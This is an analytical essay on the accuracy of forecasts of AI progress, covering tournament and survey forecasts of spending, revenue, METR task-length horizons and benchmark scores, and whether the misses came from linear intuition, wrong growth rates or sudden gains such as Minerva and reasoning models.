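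Forecasts of spending erred in the other direction. In the XPT, the median forecast for compute spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Hadshar compared these with Epoch AI's estimates, which put the largest training run at $60 million in 2023 and growth in spending at 34% to 91% a year. At that pace, the 2024 figure would be between $80 million and $115 million, two to three times the superforecasters' median. This comparison is rougher than a scored result because it relies on an estimate for 2023 and an assumed growth rate, and Epoch AI may have defined the largest run differently from the tournament.

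The long-range forecasts were lower still. The superforecasters' answers imply that spending will grow by 6% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050, and the experts' answers imply 6% to 20%. Linear thinking could produce numbers like these. Someone who believes that spending is growing by 60% a year might add 60% of the 2024 amount every year until 2050. Spending would then reach about 17 times its 2024 level, which is equivalent to compound growth of only 11% a year.

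The participants' written reasons suggest that they expected a slowdown instead. One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years." Another found that an older exponential trend had already failed. It predicted that the largest experiment of 2021 would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had cost only $4.6 million. The trend would also have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budgets of the biggest companies. Other teams mentioned belt-tightening at Meta and Google, cheaper computation, and a shortage of text to train on. One team described its lower estimates as present costs with "a modest multiplier", which could be anchoring as easily as an argument about the future.

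The clearest evidence that some participants could project exponential growth comes from a question about efficiency. Participants forecast how much less computation researchers would need to train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. By 2019 the improvement was 44-fold. One team extended the exponential trend exactly, multiplying 44 by 8.7 for the four years to 2024 and by 222 for the ten years to 2030, to reach 382 and 9,768. Linear extrapolation would have given about 69 and 105. Another team noted that efficiency had been doubling every 16 months, and most of its members assumed that pace would continue.

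That doubling time corresponds to growth of 68% a year. The superforecasters' range for 2024 to 2030 was 23% to 58%, and the experts' was 41% to 70%, so both groups mostly expected efficiency to improve more slowly than before. One team argued that such fast growth "usually revert[s] to the mean", so it had noticed the exponential growth, whether or not its reason was a good one.

Small differences in growth rates led to large differences in forecast dates. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into an Epoch AI model of when AI would be able to raise world economic growth above 15% a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending affected the date more than any other input.

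### Carbon capture and green hydrogen

The same tournament asked about two climate technologies, and participants greatly overestimated progress in both. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among domain experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, a much larger proportional error than in any AI forecast discussed here. Direct air capture was supposed to grow exponentially from almost nothing, and if it had, people with exponential growth bias should have underestimated it. The participants instead predicted rapid growth that didn't happen.

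Green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Linear extrapolation also makes forecasts of a falling price too low, but the effect over two years is small. If a price falls by 20% a year, it will be 64% of the original after two years, while a linear forecast would put it at 60%. The forecasts for hydrogen were at least 40% too low, so the forecasters must have expected the wrong rate of decline.

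Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate. The difference may therefore reflect experts' enthusiasm for their own subject more than skill at estimating compound growth.

### AI companies' revenue

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year, so it exceeds the year's actual total when a company is growing. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's analyst called this the survey's most striking result, because the respondents probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

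Part of the error came from a low starting figure. The survey gave respondents a base of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents who explained their forecasts assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

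The table separates the two errors. A forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the survey's base.

| Starting revenue | Growth in a year | Revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion | 3.4-fold (median forecast) | $16 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3.4-fold | $22 billion |
| $4.7 billion | 4.8-fold | $22 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 4.8-fold | $30 billion |

Correcting either error alone raises the forecast to about $22 billion, so the outdated base and the low growth rate contributed about equally to the miss. This assumes that respondents took $4.7 billion as the December figure, but some may have noticed that it was four months old. If they did, their forecast implies 3.4-fold growth over sixteen months, or 2.5-fold a year, which is in the middle of the range that many of them mentioned. In that case, almost all of the miss came from underestimating the growth rate.

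Linear extrapolation could also have produced the revenue forecast. Revenue that grows 4.8-fold in a year grows by about 14% a month. Someone who started from the correct base and knew that rate, but added 14% of the starting amount each month, would have forecast about $17 billion. The reasons respondents gave make this unlikely. People who say that revenue will grow "2-3×" are already multiplying by a yearly growth factor, so a one-year forecast requires no further compounding. However, only 33 respondents explained their answers, and most were vague about which trend they had extended.

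The respondents did, however, overestimate growth in the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected it to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached 0.6%.

### How METR measures task length

METR starts with people. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the system's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

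P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a seventh if β is 0.7. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was about five hours and the 80% horizon was 42 minutes.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates what the 50% means with GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

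At METR's original doubling time of seven months, horizons become 3.3 times as long in a year, but later models improved faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the updated data, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. At 4.3 months, horizons become about seven times as long in a year. Using the recent trend instead of the long-run one therefore at least doubles a one-year forecast.

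The measurements have wide margins of error, especially for the best models. The test suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so METR has little basis for an upper limit when a system solves most of the longest ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR added a warning that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Many of the human times for the longest tasks are also guesses. A statistician who works with METR wrote, in a comment on the reanalysis, that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

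The estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve. According to METR (2026), reasonable alternatives to its logistic fit would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Doubling an 80% horizon is equivalent to several months of progress. In the reanalysis, the statistician argues instead that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. People who work on METR's model replied that its curve already reflects much of that variation, and the statistician's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

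Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, with automatic scoring and no interaction with colleagues. These limitations are a good reason not to assume that a model with an eight-hour horizon can replace a worker for a day. They matter less for forecasts of the horizon itself, which predict the number METR publishes.

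### A forecast that used the right shape

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, predicted how long the longest AI task horizon would be by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, from Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a higher median because the recent pace might have been faster.

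Five weeks later METR published its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be above 100 hours. Given the margin of error in METR's estimate, she also cited evidence that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and that AI agents had made progress on larger projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

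Her forecast of growth from 5 hours to 24 in the thirteen months after Opus 4.5's release implies a doubling time of about six months. Her 80th percentile of 40 hours implies about 4.4 months, and the revised guess of 100 hours implies three. She had therefore given roughly a one-in-five chance to growth at least as fast as the reanalysis's central estimate. Linear extrapolation would have given a lower forecast than her 24 hours. The horizon rose by about 2.7 hours between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, and the same gain every three and a half months would bring it to only about 15 hours by the end of 2026.

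Cotra's forecast compounded correctly but used the wrong rate, and unusually, she wrote that rate down. METR's later investigation of Anthropic suggests that the rate itself was changing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Someone who fitted a trend to the years up to 2025 would have missed most of that speedup, however well they understood exponential growth. But Cotra is only one forecaster, and she knows this measure exceptionally well, so her reasoning may not be typical.

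### When will AI complete eight-hour tasks?

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that LEAP's panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. LEAP also asked when a system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answers were 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

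The survey opened 8.4 months before the end of the year. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours over that period is 1.18 doublings, or one every 7.1 months. The superforecasters' median implies one every 6.9 months. Both rates match the long-run trend almost exactly, so the panel appears to have assumed exponential growth at the older rate in its short-range forecasts.

At the same pace, the horizon would grow from 3.4 to 8 hours in another nine months, by September 2027. Both groups gave later dates. The next table compares their answers with projections based on several simple assumptions, all starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026.

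| Assumption | End of 2026 | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Rises 2 hours every 8.4 months | 3.5 hours | July 2028 |
| Doubles every 7 months in 2026, then every 15 | 3.4 hours | July 2028 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts' medians | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public's medians | 3 hours | 2037 |

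The superforecasters' two answers fit a straight line. This is the strongest evidence of linear intuition in any of the forecasts of task length, but it is weak. A slowdown to a 15-month doubling time would give the same two answers, and even uninterrupted exponential growth would reach eight hours only about four months before the start of 2028.

Linear intuition alone can't explain the experts' answers. If the horizon kept rising by as many hours a month as they forecast for 2026, it would reach eight hours in about September 2028. Their answer of 2030 implies that the monthly gain falls to a little over half that size after 2026, and the public's answer of 2037 implies an even sharper slowdown. People who merely ignored compounding would keep the gains constant, so most of the experts must have considered something else, unless they didn't connect the two questions.

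Panellists may have expected progress to slow down, perhaps because they thought longer tasks would be harder to train on or that spending couldn't keep rising at the same pace. *METR Time Horizons* states that horizons had recently grown about tenfold in a year, but one of the three trends in its chart is a slowdown to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

The wording of the questions is another possible explanation. The first is about the longest horizon, which METR reads off a fitted curve. The second is about success on tasks of "8 hours or more", which a panellist could take to include projects of several weeks. METR might also be unable to confirm the result. If the ratio for Opus 4.5 held, a system with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of more than 50 hours, well beyond the longest task in the suite. Someone who foresaw that problem might reasonably give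 a later date. As with the MATH forecasts, the two medians may also come from different people.

The second question is needed because the year-end answers alone can't distinguish Ben's error from Ann's. Doubling every seven months gives a year-end horizon of 3.4 hours. Someone who believes that the horizon recently doubled in four months, from 45 minutes to an hour and a half, but adds only another 45 minutes every four months, gets 3.1 hours, and the difference is smaller than METR's margin of error.

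The panel's year-end forecasts soon looked too low. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for December, and the experts' median was only 10% higher than the new record. If the horizon then doubled every seven months, it would reach almost 7 hours by the end of the year. The same thing happened with the revenue forecasts. METR's results can appear long after it starts an evaluation, so the panel's starting figure of 1.5 hours described an earlier generation of models. Even a forecaster who applied the right growth rate to that figure would have ended up too low.

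### Is the growth exponential?

Panellists who expected a slowdown could have cited *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which appeared ten weeks before the survey. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, instead of an exponential, to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The inflection point, where the curve is steepest, was 6 June 2025. METR had tried a similar fit for its original paper, and the inflection point was far in the future.

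Ge and colleagues' curve fits the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Errors in the horizon depend almost entirely on the newest models, because misestimating a two-minute horizon by a factor of two barely affects the total. On a logarithmic scale, an error of the same factor counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues' curve also has an extra parameter, and they tested it only on the data they used to fit it.

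New data soon cast doubt on the simple curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes near that value, its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 came eleven days after the date on the paper, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

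Ge and colleagues also propose a more flexible model, which survives this test better. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the underlying language model and one from training it to reason step by step:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this model, each ability follows its own logistic curve. The fit puts the inflection for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took over just as base models were levelling off, and growth will stop unless researchers find another improvement of the same size. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a precedent in the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology. A forecaster can't work out when the last generation will level off just from knowing that each one does.

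The paper includes a proof about a simplified version of the model, in which several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. Growth is exponential before the first inflection, slows as each curve levels off, and stops after the last. The doubling time should therefore lengthen, but in METR's data it shortens after 2024. The evidence for a slowdown thus comes from the assumed shape of the curves, not from any slowing in the data. The shorter doubling time doesn't refute the two-part model, in which reasoning appears partway through.

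On its results page, METR calls a logistic curve a poor fit because time horizons have shown no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly shift the estimated ceiling. Ge and colleagues could accept the second point, since their stated aim is to show how fragile such forecasts are. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either view. Their version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although they still disclaim any rigorous forecast in the abstract.

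The statistical reanalysis supports the modest version of their claim. It compared four paths for the growth of ability: one with exponentially growing horizons, two that allow faster growth, and one that levels off. All four fit METR's recent data about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The exponential path reaches month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in September 2028, a faster one reaches them in November 2027, and the path that levels off almost never does. One of the curves could have bent towards slower-than-exponential growth, but when fitted to the data it bent towards faster growth. A reader familiar with METR's data replied that including older models, back to 2019, would favour the exponential or something slightly faster. The essay's author added those models and found that the four paths still fitted about equally well.

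Part of the disagreement may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 systems to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with that time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By the figures in Lee's article, the best models went from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, doubling about every six months, mostly within the easier range. They then went from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in fourteen months. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, task length doubled every five months over that second period, when each doubling was harder. The easier range therefore can't explain why recent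 growth looks faster.

Very long tasks could distort the unit in the other direction. Cotra points out that a job that takes months is usually a collection of shorter tasks that a team can divide up. If AI agents learn to do the same, a system that can handle 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any length, and its time horizon would rise sharply with little improvement in underlying ability. Even a forecast that extended the exponential correctly would then be far too low.

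Evidence from ordinary work is mixed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so if the tasks stayed comparable, the length they could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Success rates are still far below those on METR's tasks, where a system with a 16-hour horizon would complete most four-hour tasks.

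The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026 and diverge after that. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The continued growth on tasks that a computer can check counts against a plateau in 2026, but with margins of error this wide, four months is a short time to detect the start of one.

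## Sudden gains from new methods

Every projection considered so far extends a smooth curve. A new method can raise the record score far above such a curve in a single day, as happened on MATH the day its first forecast resolved. If unforeseeable jumps caused the largest forecasting errors, forecasters may not have misjudged the shape or rate of growth.

### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a single advance worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden progress in many technologies, researchers measure its size by how early the advance arrived:

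years early = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a record has risen by two units a year to 600, and the next record, five years later, is 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts counts an advance more than ten years early as a discontinuity, and one more than a hundred years early as a large discontinuity.

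The researchers examined 38 trends that they had picked because jumps seemed likely. Ten events produced a clear jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. The jump in energy per unit of weight from nuclear weapons, for example, equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, though only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

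Whether a gain counts as sudden depends on the past rate it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges using judgement to choose that rate. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. Someone who assumes the wrong shape can therefore mistake ordinary growth for a jump. For example, if a quantity doubles every year, from 5 to 10 and then to 80 three years later, a person who expects five more units a year will conclude that the 80 arrived eleven years early.

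A ten-year threshold is also far too high for benchmark forecasts. AI Impacts would not count an advance that came three years early, but such an advance can make a forecast for next June badly wrong.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by further training PaLM, Google's general language model, on mathematical text. About half of the text came from research papers, and most of the rest came from web pages containing formulas. Their software removed the web pages' formatting but kept the mathematical notation. Steinhardt noted in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* that earlier datasets had often filtered this notation out.

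The researchers tested each model on MATH by showing it four problems with worked solutions, then a new problem to solve step by step. To get the record score, they had the largest model attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer. Majority voting helps because correct attempts all produce the same answer, while wrong attempts tend to produce many different ones.

The researchers did this with models of three sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

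| MATH score | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one attempt | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, majority vote | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

In the largest model, the mathematical training added 25 points and the voting another 17. In log-odds, the training added 1.7 and the voting 0.7. These results don't isolate the effect of step-by-step solutions, because Minerva wrote them both with and without voting. Step-by-step solutions and voting are also hard to separate even in principle, because voting on the final answer works best when the model reaches it through working that varies between attempts.

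Model size mattered less than one might expect. The smallest Minerva, which had a sixtieth as many parameters as the largest, scored 25.4% with voting, twice the 12.7% that Hypermind's forecasters had predicted for the best system.

The jump also looks larger than it was because the old record of 6.9% was out of date. It came from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, the latest model OpenAI had made available to the public, and it scored 19.1%. Anyone with access could have nearly tripled the record, and beaten the forecast of 12.7%, before Minerva appeared. In log-odds, the step from 6.9% to 19.1% is more than two-fifths of the whole rise to 50.3%.

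Another test in the same paper supports this interpretation. Other researchers had already tried PaLM with majority voting on GSM8k, a set of school word problems, so the record there was up to date. Minerva raised it only from 74.4% to 78.5%, a gain of 0.2 in log-odds, compared with 2.6 on MATH, which researchers had neglected.

AI Impacts' formula gives no usable answer for MATH because the record had barely moved, and dividing by a rate near zero makes any gain look enormous. It is better to compare the result with the forecasters' own predictions. They expected about 50% in mid-2025, so Minerva came roughly three years early. Wu, one of the model's creators, listed this among its achievements in *Minerva* (2022), a message to fellow mathematicians two days after the release.

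Leaked answers could have produced a similar jump without any gain in ability, so the researchers checked for them. They took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had most consistently answered correctly and searched the mathematical web pages for close matches, but found none of the questions. Changing the wording or numbers in twenty other problems didn't systematically lower the scores. The gain seems real, though the researchers estimate that about 8% of that model's correct answers rested on faulty reasoning.

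### Reasoning models and the steeper trend after 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and announced o3 in December. These models reason at length before answering, often trying an approach, checking it and starting again. OpenAI trained them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. They also use far more computation on each question. Written working and extra computation per question had already raised Minerva's scores, though its 64 attempts at each question were independent of one another.

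According to Epoch AI, the record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced o3. That is a gain of 2.7 in log-odds, or 2.4 using the 18.7% Epoch AI later measured. The gain was about as large as Minerva's. As with MATH, there was no earlier trend, so the gain can't be converted into years of progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does have an earlier trend. Epoch AI puts o1-mini at 136.6, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of the previous June. Epoch AI estimates that models without o1-mini's kind of reasoning improve by 6 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 1.1 years, so it came about ten months early. The record had risen by 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate the gain came almost two years early. The bottom of o1-mini's 90% confidence interval is 133, and a score that low would have been only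 about three months early at the faster rate.

The advance in general ability equaled at most a year or two of progress, while the FrontierMath score rose twelvefold. Models without the new training reached o1-mini's level in February 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. o1 had already scored 142.7.

In its 2026 comparison of growth curves, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as steep. The steeper trend matters more for forecasts than the one-off gain, because a forecaster who had allowed for the gain but kept the old rate would still have underestimated progress by more each year.

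The date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 on the index and in October 2024 on METR's time horizons, where the speedup was smaller, at 40%. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model came out.

The method may be responsible for that gap. The usual way to find a break is to fit two straight lines that must meet. If the record jumps and then rises faster, the second line has to start below the jump to meet the first, so the fitted break comes too early. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a three-point jump in September would move the break back to April. o1-mini was about four points ahead of the best ordinary model that month. An April break is therefore compatible with a change in September, though a real speedup that began before reasoning models would look much the same.

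The size and cause of the speedup are also uncertain. The index uses scores going back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that its values before 2023 are highly uncertain, which affects any estimate of the earlier slope. Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be gradual, while their method looks for a single break. Longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer arrived within a few months of one another, so one can't tell from the trend which mattered most.

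It is fairly certain that records in mathematics and programming rose faster in 2025 than in 2023. It is unclear in which month the pace changed, or whether it also changed in other kinds of work. The only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

### Do abilities appear without warning?

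An older dispute about what happens as language models get larger is relevant to whether anyone could have foreseen such gains. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. On such a task, forecasters can't use small models' scores to predict how a larger model will do.

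Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp rise often comes from the scoring. Many tests give full marks for a completely correct answer and nothing otherwise. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

A problem with ten steps shows how this works. Suppose that every step must be right and that errors are independent.

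| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays low and then shoots up. Majority voting has a similar effect. If the correct answer goes from slightly less common than the leading wrong answer to slightly more common, the model's score on that problem goes from zero to full marks.

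Later work partly supports each side. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities stay at chance until a model's prediction error falls below a certain level, even with scoring that gives partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training small models directly on a task makes the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. If training compute doubles every five months, that gives up to about ten months' warning.

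If abilities really do appear abruptly, a forecaster who sees only small models can't know when a score will rise sharply and should give a wide range. If the abruptness comes from scoring, a forecaster can anticipate the rise, but only by measuring the success rate on each step and knowing how it translates into a final score. For example, a model with an 80% success rate per step would solve 33% of five-step problems and 11% of ten-step problems. Hypermind's contestants had no published figures of this kind for MATH.

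Neither view accounts for much of Minerva's gain. PaLM's scores rose gradually with model size, from 1.5% to 4.4% to 8.8%. In log-odds, the increases were 1.1 and then 0.7, each for a model seven to nine times larger. Another increase of 0.7, from a model about eight times larger than the biggest PaLM, would have given a score of roughly 16%. Minerva's gain came from changing the training text while keeping model size fixed, which a chart of score against size would not have shown.

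Some of that change was foreseeable when Hypermind's contest closed in September 2021. Researchers had already trained language models on computer code and found that they became much better at programming, so forecasters could reasonably have guessed that someone would train a large model on mathematical text and see a similar gain. But the papers that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for step-by-step prompting and majority voting did not appear until late 2021 and 2022, so forecasters could hardly have known that the model's creators would use those methods to improve its results.

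### Unforeseen jumps should still widen a forecast

A forecaster who can't predict a particular breakthrough can still estimate how likely one is. For example, a forecaster in 2021 might expect a MATH score between 8% and 18% if progress is ordinary, with every value in that range equally likely. The median is then 13% and the 95th percentile is 17.5%. If the forecaster also allows a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough that lifts the score to between 25% and 60%, the median rises only to about 14%, but the 95th percentile rises to 51%.

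Minerva's 50.3% would fall just inside that range. Forecasters who couldn't foresee the jump could therefore reasonably give a median of 12.7%, but they were wrong to give almost no probability to 50%.

Hypermind's forecasters made this kind of mistake repeatedly. In three of their four forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2022 and 2023, the result fell far into the upper tail. If each result had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, three or more of four would do so about once in 2,000 sets. The two misses in 2022 had different immediate causes, since Minerva set the MATH record and DeepMind's Chinchilla set the MMLU record. Even if the two count as a single surprise, two misses out of three would have a probability below 1%. The limit on how wide a range contestants could enter partly explains the misses, mainly on MMLU.

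After Minerva showed how large a jump could be, some forecasters adjusted. For MATH in 2024, Steinhardt's median was almost the same as the typical AI expert's in the XPT, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with the expert's 95%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he attributes the difference to having practised calibration. The eventual record of 94.8% was comfortably within his range and just inside the typical expert's.

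Steinhardt also recorded the reasoning behind his forecast for June 2023, which allows a more detailed test. In July 2022 he listed ways researchers might improve on Minerva and how many points each might add. A year later he estimated how much each had contributed to the new record.

| Source of improvement | Points expected in 2022 | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among answers than majority voting | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
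| More mathematical training text | 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4, but probably wouldn't happen | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, not certain to happen | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, assuming that only some of these improvements would happen. In his judgement, most did. The result in the first row is zero only because of the contest's rules. The record-setting team had also found a better method for choosing among answers, worth about 10 points, but had trained it on data the rules didn't allow.

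Steinhardt's list alone pointed to about 64%, below the actual result of 69.6%, because he had expected only some of the improvements. His final median was still slightly too high because he had also considered the overall trend.

The estimates in the last column are partly guesswork. OpenAI hadn't published the size of GPT-4 or the details of its training, and Steinhardt divided up a total he already knew. But his list shows that someone who knows the field can name most of the sources of next year's progress, even without knowing which lab will combine them or when.

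Such a list can also mislead a forecaster who considers each item separately. Suppose there are six possible advances, each worth 8 points and each with a 40% chance of happening within the year. A forecaster who counts only the advances that are more likely than not to happen will predict no gain. But the average gain is about 19 points, and if the advances are independent, there is a 95% chance of at least one. This error would make forecasts too low year after year, even if forecasters understood compounding. Nobody has tested how often AI forecasters make it.

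Sudden gains explain the smaller misses less well than the larger ones. In the Metaculus tournament, the crowd's forecasts for image and language benchmarks were often a point or two too low, even though there was no sudden gain like Minerva's on those benchmarks.

### Do jumps average out into a trend?

One reply is that new methods arrive so often that their effects blend into a smooth trend. If so, forecasters wouldn't need to predict any particular method, because extending the trend would already account for the next one.

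Trend extrapolation works better for a broad index than for one benchmark. Suppose a score's log-odds rise by an average of 1 a year. If small advances arrive at random, averaging twenty a year, and each adds 0.05, the yearly gain will usually be between about 0.8 and 1.2. If large advances arrive at random, averaging one a year, and each adds 1, there is a 37% chance of no progress in a given year and an 8% chance of three or more advances. Three would lift a score from 7% to 60%. A forecaster therefore needs a much wider range in the second case, even though the long-run trend is the same.

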